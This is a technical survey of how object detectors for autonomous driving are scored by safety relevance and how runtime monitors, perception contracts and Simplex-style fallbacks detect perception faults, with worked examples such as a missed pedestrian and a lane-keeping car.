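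## Measuring the errors that matter for safety

Closed-loop simulation is too slow for comparing every version of a detector. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) tested lidar detectors in CARLA. Each detector took three days to complete the routes, while scoring its recorded output against the ground truth took about four minutes. Researchers therefore usually rank detectors by such scores, but the standard scores ignore how dangerous each error is.

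### Standard detection scores

For an object detector, precision is the share of its reports that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. The detector attaches a confidence to each report, and average precision combines precision and recall over a range of confidence thresholds:

AP = sum over all thresholds n of P_n × (R_n − R_{n−1})

P_n and R_n are the detector's precision and recall at the nth threshold, counting from the strictest. Mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over classes such as cars and pedestrians.

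Suppose a test set contains 80 cars and 20 pedestrians, and two detectors produce no false positives. Their precision is always 1, so AP is the share of objects found. Detector A misses ten parked cars 45 m away, while detector B misses one pedestrian 15 m ahead of a car driving at 10 m/s.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Cars found | 70 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Pedestrians found | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
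| Recall over all objects | 90% | 99% |
| mAP | 93.75% | 97.5% |

Detector B has better scores than detector A, although only B's mistake is likely to kill someone. If the test set had fewer than eight pedestrians, detector A would have the higher mAP, but only because each pedestrian would count for more.

The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) gives half its weight to mAP and half to how accurately the detector measures the objects it finds, including their position, size, heading and speed. These accuracy measurements leave out a missed pedestrian, because the detector reports no position to check.

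### Comparing plans

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, score a detector by its effect on a planner. They trained a neural network on 1.2 million recorded trajectories to predict where a car will be over the next four seconds or so, as probabilities over a grid of 30 cm squares. The network makes one prediction from the true objects, P, and another from the detected objects, Q. The score, called PKL, adds up the difference between them:

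PKL = sum over future times of D(P‖Q)

D(P‖Q) = sum over all squares z of P(z) × ln(P(z)/Q(z))

With only two squares, one before the missed pedestrian and one beyond, the planner gives a 90% probability to stopping short if its input includes the pedestrian and 10% if it doesn't. The difference between the two distributions is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9) = 1.76. If the ten parked cars have no effect on the plan, missing them adds nothing.

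Philion and colleagues removed five vehicles from each nuScenes scene and varied which ones. PKL rose when the missing vehicles were close or fast, while NDS hardly changed. They also showed people pairs of detection errors on which the two scores disagreed and asked which error was more dangerous. Of 730 responses, 79% agreed with PKL. This is good evidence that PKL matches people's intuition about danger better than NDS does, although some comments suggested that participants had misunderstood the task. The study didn't test whether the errors would cause a crash.

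Planner-centred scores also depend on the planner, so *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns that they are comparable only if they come from the same planner. A leading detector got its best PKL score in a scene where it reported several pedestrians who didn't exist. These false detections made no difference because the car was waiting at a light, but Philion and colleagues point out that an automated taxi may need to detect people on the pavement accurately.

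A perception error can also happen to leave the planner's action unchanged. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen et al., 2026) notes that if two objects each justify hard braking, removing either one does not change the action. A detector that misses one of them therefore gets a perfect score for that frame, even if the other object moves away a second later and the missed one is still in the road.

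Pham Cong and colleagues use the planner to decide where to look more closely. They insert hypothetical objects into the scene to find where one would change the car's action. They then run the detector at high resolution on those parts of the image and on the objects that justify the current action. On three driving datasets, this method processed about a quarter of the pixels that a high-resolution search of the whole image would, and it led to the same action in about 98% of frames.

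Measuring only how far two plans differ also leaves out which way the car goes. With the small lane keeper at 0.8 m, such a score rates errors of −1.8 m and +1.8 m equally, although only the −1.8 m error takes the car out of its lane.

### Counting objects that could collide

Zone-based scores count only errors about objects that could be involved in a collision. *Interaction-Dynamics-Aware Perception Zones for Obstacle Detection Safety Evaluation* (Topan, Leung and colleagues, 2022) defines a zone as complete if it contains every safety-critical object, and sound if it contains no other objects. It requires completeness but accepts some unsoundness, which only makes the test stricter than necessary.

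Their zone contains every combination of relative position, heading and speeds from which two cars could collide before the automated one has stopped. They compute it with the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, which Lin and colleagues used to find the worst perception errors. Here the calculation finds the most dangerous movements of both cars, which can include the automated car steering towards the other one. It assumes the automated car starts braking within 0.5 seconds and then slows at 3.5 m/s².

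Topan and colleagues applied the zone to false detections, which can make a car brake suddenly and be hit from behind. A detector reported 4,644 nonexistent vehicles on nuScenes. Only 35 were inside the zone, compared with 305 inside a circle whose radius was the car's stopping distance plus an allowance for its size. At 10 m/s, that circle extends about 24 m in every direction, including behind the car. The circle can also be too small. It left out one false detection of a vehicle facing straight toward the car, although a real vehicle there could have hit the car.

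The low count is reassuring only if other drivers stay within the limits used to compute the zone. In these tests, no vehicle could exceed 20 m/s (72 km/h) or turn its wheels by more than 10°, so the same zone would be too small for a motorway. With looser limits the zone grows, and eventually almost every error counts again. Topan, Chen and colleagues (2023) made the zone smaller by computing a separate one for each manoeuvre of the automated car. These zones were up to 76% smaller and still complete, because a car committed to one manoeuvre can reach fewer places.

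### Weighting errors by danger

A zone has a sharp edge, whereas a weighted score lets danger rise gradually. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, calculate an object's weight from its distance d, the distance r at which it will pass the car if neither changes course or speed, and the time t until then. Each quantity has a limit, D, R or T, beyond which it no longer counts:

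κ_d = max(0, 1 − (d/D)²), and likewise for κ_r and κ_t

κ = 1 − (1 − κ_d)(1 − κ_r)(1 − κ_t)

Recall is then the total weight of the detected objects, calculated from their estimated positions and speeds, divided by the true total weight of all objects. A similar formula for precision gives more weight to false alarms that seem close or on a collision course.

The weights depend heavily on the limits. With D = 20 m, R = 5 m and T = 4 s, the missed pedestrian has a weight of 1, and a parked car 45 m ahead and 6 m to the side has a weight of 0. With D = 50 m, R = 50 m and T = 30 s, the parked car's weight rises to 0.9997, so detector A's ten misses together count almost ten times as much as the missed pedestrian.

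Ceccarelli and Montecchi tried 1,500 combinations of limits on nine detectors. The ranking differed from the AP ranking in 567 combinations when a detection had to be within 0.5 m of the object, and in 1,425 when it had to be within 4 m. Many of these changes are probably between detectors with nearly equal scores. In one 4 m example, the detector with the highest AP dropped to third, but the top three were within 0.005 of each other on both scores.

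Another weakness of the formula is that it sets κ_r and κ_t to zero if a vehicle ahead drives at exactly the car's own velocity. With D = 20 m, missing that vehicle at 25 m carries no penalty, although the vehicle could brake at any moment.

In *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (2024), Lyssenko and colleagues use time to collision and assume the car keeps to its lane, so it could reach fewer pedestrians. They apply this idea to training the detector as well as evaluating it.

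Weights have no physical unit, so it is hard to say what a weighted recall of 0.93 means for passengers. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, instead calculate how hard the car would have to brake. For an obstacle at distance R that the car approaches at a constant closing speed v, with reaction time τ, the required braking is

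a = v² / (2(R − vτ))

With τ = 0.3 s, stopping for the pedestrian 15 m ahead requires braking at 4.2 m/s², just above the 4 m/s² that Kaul and colleagues call critical. If the detector still misses the pedestrian half a second later, the required braking rises to 7.1 m/s². The score for a missed object is the highest required braking during the miss. The score for a false detection is the average braking multiplied by the duration, which gives the speed lost unnecessarily.

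On nuScenes, one lidar system detected more nonexistent cars than another (40,172 against 36,239) but caused a third less unnecessary braking, because its false detections didn't last as long. Across all the tests, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the critical thresholds.

Not all of the remaining errors are dangerous. The collision check ignored lanes and road boundaries, so it rated some missed cars as critical even though they were outside the ego vehicle's path. These made up about 90% of the critical misses on nuScenes and were typically more than 20 m to the side. Kaul and colleagues recommend using their scores to find cases to examine, not to replace closed-loop tests.

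The score in *EPSM* (2025) includes how severe a collision would be, and the one in *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) accounts for uncertainty in how pedestrians and other vulnerable road users will move. The score in *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) compares the corners of the detected and true boxes instead of their centres, because planning depends on how much room the vehicle has.

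### Which scores predict collisions

All these scores rest on a plausible idea of danger, but few papers check them against actual driving. Schreier and colleagues did so with 16 detectors on 36 simulated routes, using the same planner throughout. They measured how strongly each score correlated with the number of collisions, where 1 is a perfect relationship:

| Score | Correlation with collisions |
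|---|---|
| AP, with nearby objects weighted more | 0.955 |
| NDS | 0.907 |
| AP | 0.903 |
| Average distance between plans | 0.770 |
| Distance between the plans' end points | 0.653 |

The standard scores did much better than their critics would expect, probably because a detector that misses many distant cars tends to miss more nearby ones too. The planner-centred scores did worst, but Schreier and colleagues didn't test PKL itself. They measured the distance between plans, which doesn't distinguish a swerve towards a pedestrian from a swerve away.

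With only 16 detectors, the 95% confidence interval for AP's correlation runs from about 0.74 to 0.97, so the small differences at the top of the table could be due to chance. A metric that correlates well across many detectors can also misrank two similar ones. In simulations by Piazzoni and colleagues, camera and lidar detected a pedestrian about equally often, but only the camera setup kept failing.

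A newer score, USC, checks whether the detected box covers the whole object as seen from the car. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) reports validating it against collision rates in closed-loop simulation.

For complete driving programs, scores from recorded data can be less reliable. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight programs and found a correlation of only 0.45 between their collision scores on recorded scenes and their closed-loop driving scores. Most programs had collision scores near the maximum, so there was little difference between them. A combined score that also rewards progress along the route had a correlation of 0.90. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found weaker correlations than earlier studies, and improved them by 13% in CARLA by weighting errors by uncertainty.

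### The contract-satisfaction rate

A perception contract provides a score of its own. Given N labelled pairs of a true state x and an estimate y, the contract-satisfaction rate is

(number of pairs with y ∈ M(x)) / N

Hsieh and colleagues call this share precision, but it is unrelated to the precision of an object detector. A contract for a braking system might require perception to report every object in the car's path within braking distance. Detector A would satisfy this contract despite its ten misses, while detector B's single miss would violate it.

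The zone proposed by Topan and colleagues works much like a perception contract, because it permits any error outside its boundary. The zone is meant to hold for any planner that brakes soon and hard enough. A perception contract uses the actual controller, so it can permit more errors. Unlike a planner-centred score, it also permits errors that change the plan, as long as the car stays safe.

The rate at which a detector satisfies the contract is informative only if the contract is neither too strict, as in Hsieh and colleagues' tests at the lane centre, nor so loose that any detector gets 100%. Even then, the violation rate isn't the probability of a crash. In Li and colleagues' landing simulations, every aircraft stayed in its corridor despite some contract violations.

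A high rate of contract satisfaction can hide a serious weakness when most frames are easy. Suppose one frame in 100 contains a pedestrian within the braking distance. A detector that misses half of these pedestrians satisfies the contract in 99.5% of frames, and a detector that never reports anything satisfies it in 99%. Engineers should therefore also calculate the rate for only those frames in which the contract requires a detection, which is 50% for the first detector and 0% for the second.

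When several detectors reach 100%, engineers can compare how far their estimates are from the edge of the permitted set. For the small lane keeper, this margin is

2 − |y − 2d|

It is largest when y = 2d, so a detector that doubles every offset does better than one that is exactly right. The controller corrects only half of the estimated offset, so doubling the estimate makes it correct the full offset. If engineers later retune the controller to correct the whole estimate, the same detector sends the car from d to −d at every step, and a car that starts at one edge of its lane swings back and forth between the two edges.

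## Detecting contract violations and switching to a fallback

Engineers can calculate a contract-satisfaction rate only on labelled data, because checking whether an estimate y lies in the permitted set M(x) requires the true state x. A car on the road has no access to x, which was also an obstacle to validating interval models online. A monitor, a program that checks the system while it runs, therefore has to detect violations indirectly.

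### Working back from the estimate

A contract lists the permitted estimates for each state. Miao and colleagues turn it around and define the preimage of an estimate, which contains every state in which the contract permits that estimate:

M⁻¹(y) = { x : y ∈ M(x) }

If perception conforms to the contract, the true state always lies in the preimage.

At offset d, the small lane keeper's contract permits estimates from 2d − 2 to 2d + 2. An estimate y is therefore consistent with offsets from 0.5y − 1 to 0.5y + 1, cut off at the edges of the lane. This set of offsets is the estimate's preimage. An estimate of 3 fits any offset from 0.5 m to 1 m, and an estimate of 0 fits every offset in the lane. Only estimates below −4 or above 4 fit no safe state, so a single frame rarely exposes a violation.

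Information from the previous step helps a lot. Suppose the last known position and the last steering command place the car between −0.2 m and 0.2 m. There are then three cases:

- An estimate between −1.6 and 1.6 satisfies the contract wherever the car is in that range.
- An estimate between 1.6 and 2.4, on either side, satisfies it at some of the possible offsets but not at others, so the monitor can't tell.
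- An estimate beyond 2.4 on either side violates it at all of them.

An estimate of 3 is therefore certainly a violation. It would move the car 1.5 m to the left and out of its lane.

This contract is too loose to supply the starting range, because its preimages can be as wide as the lane. A tighter contract, fitted to the errors that perception usually makes, gives a narrower range. For example, if errors stay below 0.2 m, each estimate locates the car to within 0.2 m. A monitor could track the car with the tight contract and use the loose one to judge whether an error is dangerous. But if perception breaks the tight contract without triggering an alarm, the tracked range is wrong, which makes every later check that relies on it wrong too.

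### A quadcopter that measures again

Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) learned such a range from data in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*. Their inverse perception contract takes the system's own state and an estimate, and returns an ellipsoid that should contain the true value with high probability.

They tested it on a real quadcopter, 36 cm wide, that has to find a landing pad with its camera. A motion-capture system gives the quadcopter its own position, and standard image-processing software locates a printed marker on the pad. Most of the error occurs because the camera image lags behind the motion-capture reading, so a moving quadcopter estimates the pad's position incorrectly.

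A small neural network outputs 12 numbers, three for the ellipsoid's centre and nine for its shape. Sun and colleagues trained it on 5,000 measurements, using two penalties. One applies when the true position is outside the ellipsoid or close to its surface, and the other grows with the ellipsoid's volume. Without the volume penalty, the network could avoid the first penalty by outputting an ellipsoid as large as the room.

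The quadcopter may stop its motors only within 5 cm of the pad's position in each horizontal direction and at most 5 cm above it. If the ellipsoid fits into a box of that size, the quadcopter lands. Otherwise it flies towards the centre of the ellipsoid, stops at its surface and measures again, although the new measurement is not guaranteed to be more accurate than the last. With the pad in ten random places, all ten landings succeeded. When the program instead treated each estimate as exact, nine of ten failed. At 95% confidence, ten successes rule out only success rates below 74%, but the difference between the two results is convincing.

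Sun and colleagues then increased the camera's lag by storing more images in its buffer. The true position was outside the ellipsoid in 0.19% of measurements with one stored image, as in training, and in 11.05% with five. The network has no input for the lag, so it can't enlarge the ellipsoid when the lag grows. The 0.19% figure is hard to explain, because they describe about 300 measurements per setting and a single miss would be 0.33%.

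Their theorem adds little to the flight results. Its bound on the miss rate includes the term

12 × (L/α) × √(p/N)

where p is the number of network parameters, N the number of measurements, L the network's sensitivity to its parameters, and α a training setting. With roughly 10,000 parameters and 5,000 measurements, the square root is about 1.4. The bound then exceeds 100% unless L/α is below about 0.06. The theorem also assumes independent measurements, whereas these came from continuous flights.

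### Acting on the riskiest state

Miao and colleagues' cruise control uses the preimage to correct the controller's input. The controller uses a risk formula to select the state closest to danger among those in both the preimage and the invariant, then acts as if the car were in that state. If the camera places the vehicle ahead at 30 m but the preimage runs from 18 m to 35 m, the controller brakes as if the vehicle were at 18 m.

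The method provably keeps the car safe if perception conforms and if every command that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. Braking usually meets the second condition, since braking that is hard enough for a gap of 18 m is also hard enough for one of 35 m, but steering often doesn't. Suppose the small lane keeper's estimate is 0, so the preimage covers the whole lane, and the risk is the distance from the centre. If the program picks the right-hand edge, the controller steers 0.5 m to the left, and a car that is really at −0.8 m ends up at −1.3 m. A narrower preimage would reduce this problem. Miao and colleagues chose the weights in their risk formula by trial, so the evidence that the method works for steering comes from their experiments.

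A Bayesian neural network learned the preimage from 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates. Its weights are random, so it returns a different state each time it processes the same estimate. The spread of these states forms the preimage.

The tests combined three roads, six weather settings and three controllers into 54 simulated scenarios. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather were safe with the real perception module. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe. These 33 took an average of 2.8% longer than with perfect perception, so the correction didn't work simply by making the car drive very slowly.

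On new data, the learned preimage contained the true state 91.2% of the time, so the proof's main assumption fails for about one estimate in 11. According to the logs, the 12 remaining failures are linked to these misses, but the misses don't fully explain them. Nine failures involved one steering controller, three involved a second and none involved the third, although all three controllers drove on the same roads in the same weather. Some controllers may tolerate less error, or may steer the car into states that are rare in the training data.

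### Comparing sensors

A monitor can also compare outputs that should agree. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone built one for the driving software Apollo (*Monitoring of Perception Systems*, 2022). It compares the objects reported by lidar, camera, radar and the program that merges their data, two sources at a time. For each pair, it checks whether both report the same number of objects in the area they share, whether matching objects are within 2.5 m of each other, and whether they have the same class. If lidar reports two objects and the camera reports one, at least one is wrong, but this comparison can't show which.

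Identifying the faulty module requires redundancy. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) adapts a theory of fault diagnosis in multiprocessor computers. To identify up to t faulty modules, a system needs at least 2t + 1 modules, and at least t others must check each one. With fewer modules, there could be as many faulty modules as working ones, and the faulty ones could agree with each other. Five modules in a ring, each checking the next, can identify only one fault because each is checked by only one other, although five modules with more checks could identify two.

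The guarantee also depends on how reliable the comparisons are. For the Apollo monitor, Antonante and colleagues calculated how many simultaneous faults it can always identify:

| If one or both outputs are wrong, the comparison | Faults it can always identify |
|---|---|
| always fails | 5 |
| may pass, but only if both are wrong | 3 |
| may pass in any case | 0 |

The last row is the easiest to achieve in practice, but it has no formal guarantee. The researchers assumed it for the non-probabilistic method in their experiments.

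They then tested several methods in simulated scenarios designed to make perception fail. The most accurate method for identifying faults, which weighs all the comparisons by probability, found 67% of the faults, and 85% of the faults it reported were real. Raising an alarm whenever any comparison fails was more accurate for detecting whether anything was wrong (89% against 77%), because the probabilistic method sometimes treats a failed comparison as a false alarm. This simpler rule is better suited to triggering a fallback, which only requires detecting that something is wrong.

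In another scenario, a deer was on the road. Radar detected it but the camera didn't, and the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car was driving at 8.43 m/s and needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. But as the car came closer, the deer left the radar's field of view. The camera and lidar could have detected the deer but both missed it, so their outputs were consistent and the alarm stopped until the radar detected the deer again. A car that resumed driving whenever the alarm stopped would have driven towards the deer. The monitor should keep the alarm on until the object's disappearance has been explained.

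### What consistency over time can miss

Comparing outputs over time reveals sudden errors, such as an object vanishing in the middle of the road or a car jumping sideways by a metre. When Antonante and colleagues added such checks, the best method's precision for faults in the sensors' outputs rose from about 90% to 97%.

A constant error passes these checks. Suppose the small lane keeper is 0.4 m left of centre, but perception shifts every estimate 1.2 m to the right:

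| Step | Estimate (m) | True offset (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −1.1 |

The estimates are identical to those of a car with exact perception that starts 0.8 m right of centre and steers back, so no program that uses only these estimates and the steering commands can tell the two cars apart. A second sensor would reveal the difference unless it had the same error.

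### Unfamiliar images and broken assumptions

An out-of-distribution detector checks whether an input differs from the network's training data, for example by raising an alarm when a measure of the network's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. It doesn't need the true state or a second sensor. But it doesn't measure contract violations directly, because a network can estimate the state accurately from an unfamiliar image and inaccurately from a familiar one. The TaxiNet guard checks for patterns that accompanied known errors, which are more closely related to contract violations. Out-of-distribution detectors can also miss changes that don't show up in single images, such as the longer camera lag in the quadcopter experiment, which delays each image without altering it.

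False alarms are a problem even for a good detector. Suppose one image in 1,000 causes a violation, and the detector flags 95% of those images and 1% of the others. In 100,000 images, it would raise 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones. At 10 images a second, that is a false alarm about every ten seconds. Waiting for three alarms in a row would reduce this to about one every 28 hours if false alarms were independent, but they tend to come in runs, so the real improvement would be smaller. The wait also delays every correct alarm by 0.2 seconds.

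Other monitors check assumptions that a safety proof makes about the vehicle and its surroundings. If the small car's proof assumes that wind pushes the car at most 0.1 m per step, a motion sensor can detect a 0.3 m push that violates this assumption, regardless of the camera's output. When an assumption fails, the proof no longer applies, but the vehicle may still be safe.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

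The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, protects a system from a controller that nobody can verify. That controller runs the system most of the time, but a simpler, verified fallback controller takes over when a monitor detects that safety is at risk.

The system must switch while the fallback can still keep it safe. Suppose the small car can steer at most 0.3 m sideways per step and has a second, independent lane sensor that is never wrong by more than 1 m. A fallback that steers by this sensor is safe from anywhere in the lane. If the monitor takes two steps to detect a fault and switch, the faulty controller can first move the car 0.6 m, so the car must be within 0.4 m of the centre when the fault occurs. With a delay of four steps, the faulty controller could move the car 1.2 m, and even a car at the exact centre could leave its lane. The safety proof therefore has to include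 the delay.

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to obstacles that a car's main detector misses. It cites four fatal crashes with public investigation reports, in which the automated system failed to detect an obstacle or ignored a pedestrian. The main system is Apollo, and a lidar program called Depth Clustering runs alongside it. Depth Clustering uses geometry instead of a neural network, calculating the angle between neighbouring laser points and treating a steep rise as an obstacle. If Depth Clustering finds an obstacle that Apollo's list doesn't include, and the car could hit it before stopping, the car brakes.

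Because the program is simple, Bansal and colleagues could calculate how tall an obstacle must be at each distance for certain detection. In their simulated car, the lidar has a range of 100 m, but the program is sure to find an obstacle 0.75 m high only within about 21 m. The car must be able to stop in that distance D, which includes the distance it travels during the delay L before it brakes:

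D = vL + v²/2a

Here v is the speed and a the deceleration. Solving for v gives the highest safe speed:

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

(The paper prints the last term inside the square root, which doesn't follow from its own equation.) With a = 7.5 m/s² and D = 21 m, the delay has these effects:

| Delay before braking | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| 0.01 s | 17.7 m/s |
| 0.05 s | 17.4 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 14.4 m/s |
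| 1 s | 11.8 m/s |

Bansal and colleagues assumed a delay of 0.01 seconds, but their worst measured times for the two parts of the safety program add up to 0.05 seconds. The longer delay hardly changes the speed limit. But their measurements exclude time spent waiting for data, and a lidar that scans ten times a second can add another 0.1 seconds. Waiting for three alarms in a row would lower the limit from 17.7 to about 16 m/s.

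They ran 2,400 simulations of a car approaching a stationary vehicle, at starting speeds from 5 to 40 m/s. In some, they deleted the vehicle from Apollo's list. At starting speeds below the limit, the outcomes were then the same as for a car that braked from the start, which is the best possible result. Above the limit, there were more collisions than with braking from the start.

The researchers also tested Depth Clustering on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public driving data. The program adequately covered 7,402 of the 7,565 obstacles that posed a collision risk, according to an automatic check. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that none was a real miss. They blamed inaccurate labels for 153, and in the other ten the program had split one vehicle into two. This is good evidence that the program covers obstacles adequately in clear weather, although it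 depends partly on the researchers' own judgement.

The proof covers stationary obstacles above a minimum height, but not vehicles driving towards the car. It also covers only the step that separates obstacles from the ground. Later steps remove false detections, and the proof doesn't rule out that they also remove real obstacles. The fallback brakes only for obstacles that Apollo has missed, so the safety program doesn't intervene if Apollo detects an obstacle but drives into it anyway.

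### When the observations fit two states

A monitor may have to decide whether to intervene while the car's position is still uncertain. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies what such a monitor can guarantee when an unverified planner proposes actions and a gate either allows each one or switches to a fallback. The paper is a draft with theorems but no experiments.

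A common mistake is to test each proposed action separately without accounting for repeated attempts. Suppose a gate wrongly allows an unsafe action 5% of the time. If the planner keeps proposing unsafe actions until one passes, and the tests are independent, the chance that one gets through is 1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40% after ten attempts and 92% after 50. The TaxiNet guard could have the same problem, because it takes up to ten images until one passes.

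Wan and colleagues avoid this by having the gate compute a set of safe actions before it checks any proposal. The gate first finds all the states the system could be in, then allows only actions that are safe in all of them and leave the fallback able to recover. If the small car is between −0.2 m and 0.2 m, the gate allows moves of up to 0.8 m to either side, but only up to 0.1 m if the car could be anywhere between −0.9 m and 0.9 m. If no action is safe for every possible state, the fallback takes over.

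With this design, the probability of a safety violation during a run is at most

Γ + η

where Γ is the probability that the true state is ever outside the set of possible states, and η is the probability that the safety proof for the vehicle and fallback doesn't hold. If Γ is 1% and η is 0.1%, at least 98.9% of runs are safe. The bound holds for any planner, even one that changes during the run, as long as the planner can't bypass the gate. The original Simplex architecture is the special case in which the monitor knows the exact state, so that Γ is zero.

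For a car with a camera, the hard part is Γ, because the set of possible states has to contain the true state whatever the planner does. A conformal bound calibrated with one controller therefore isn't enough. Wan and colleagues assume that such a set exists, which is much the same as assuming conformance.

They also prove a limit on every possible gate. Suppose an action is safe in state A but unsafe in state B. Let ᾱ be the chance that the gate wrongly allows it in B, β the chance that the gate wrongly blocks it in A, and δ the largest difference between the probabilities that the two states give to any set of observations. Then

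ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1

If δ is 0.2, a gate that allows the action 1% of the time when it is unsafe must block it at least 79% of the time when it is safe. A better algorithm can't reduce both kinds of mistake beyond this limit unless the observations separate the two states more clearly.

The car with the constant error is the extreme case, where δ is zero. An estimate of 0.8 m could come from a car at 0.8 m with exact perception or a car at −0.4 m with the shifted camera. A move of 0.7 m to the left is safe for the car at 0.8 m but takes the car at −0.4 m to −1.1 m. The gate can still allow moves that are safe for both, up to 0.6 m left or 0.2 m right. Engineers could also prove in advance that such a shift can't happen. Otherwise, the fallback has to take over.

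### Fallbacks that share the faulty sensor

A fallback that steers by the same camera would fail in the same way. With the constant error of 1.2 m, even a verified fallback controller would take the small car out of its lane. The safety program of Bansal and colleagues relies on lidar alone, and fog shortens the lidar's range. They lower the speed limit as the range shrinks, which works only if the car can measure the lidar's current range. If the main detector also relies on lidar, the same black car may be missing from both lists, in which case comparing them raises no alarm.

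A fallback that stops the car without any lane sensor avoids a shared fault, but it can keep the car in its lane only for a short time. Suppose the small car is within 0.2 m of the centre when it stops using the camera, and wind can push it up to 0.1 m per step. The car could reach the edge of its lane after eight steps, or 0.8 seconds at ten steps a second. Braking at 7.5 m/s², it can stop in that time only from 6 m/s (about 22 km/h) or less. If the monitor needs two of the eight steps to detect the fault, the limit falls to 4.5 m/s, even if the faulty controller doesn't steer the car off course during those two steps.
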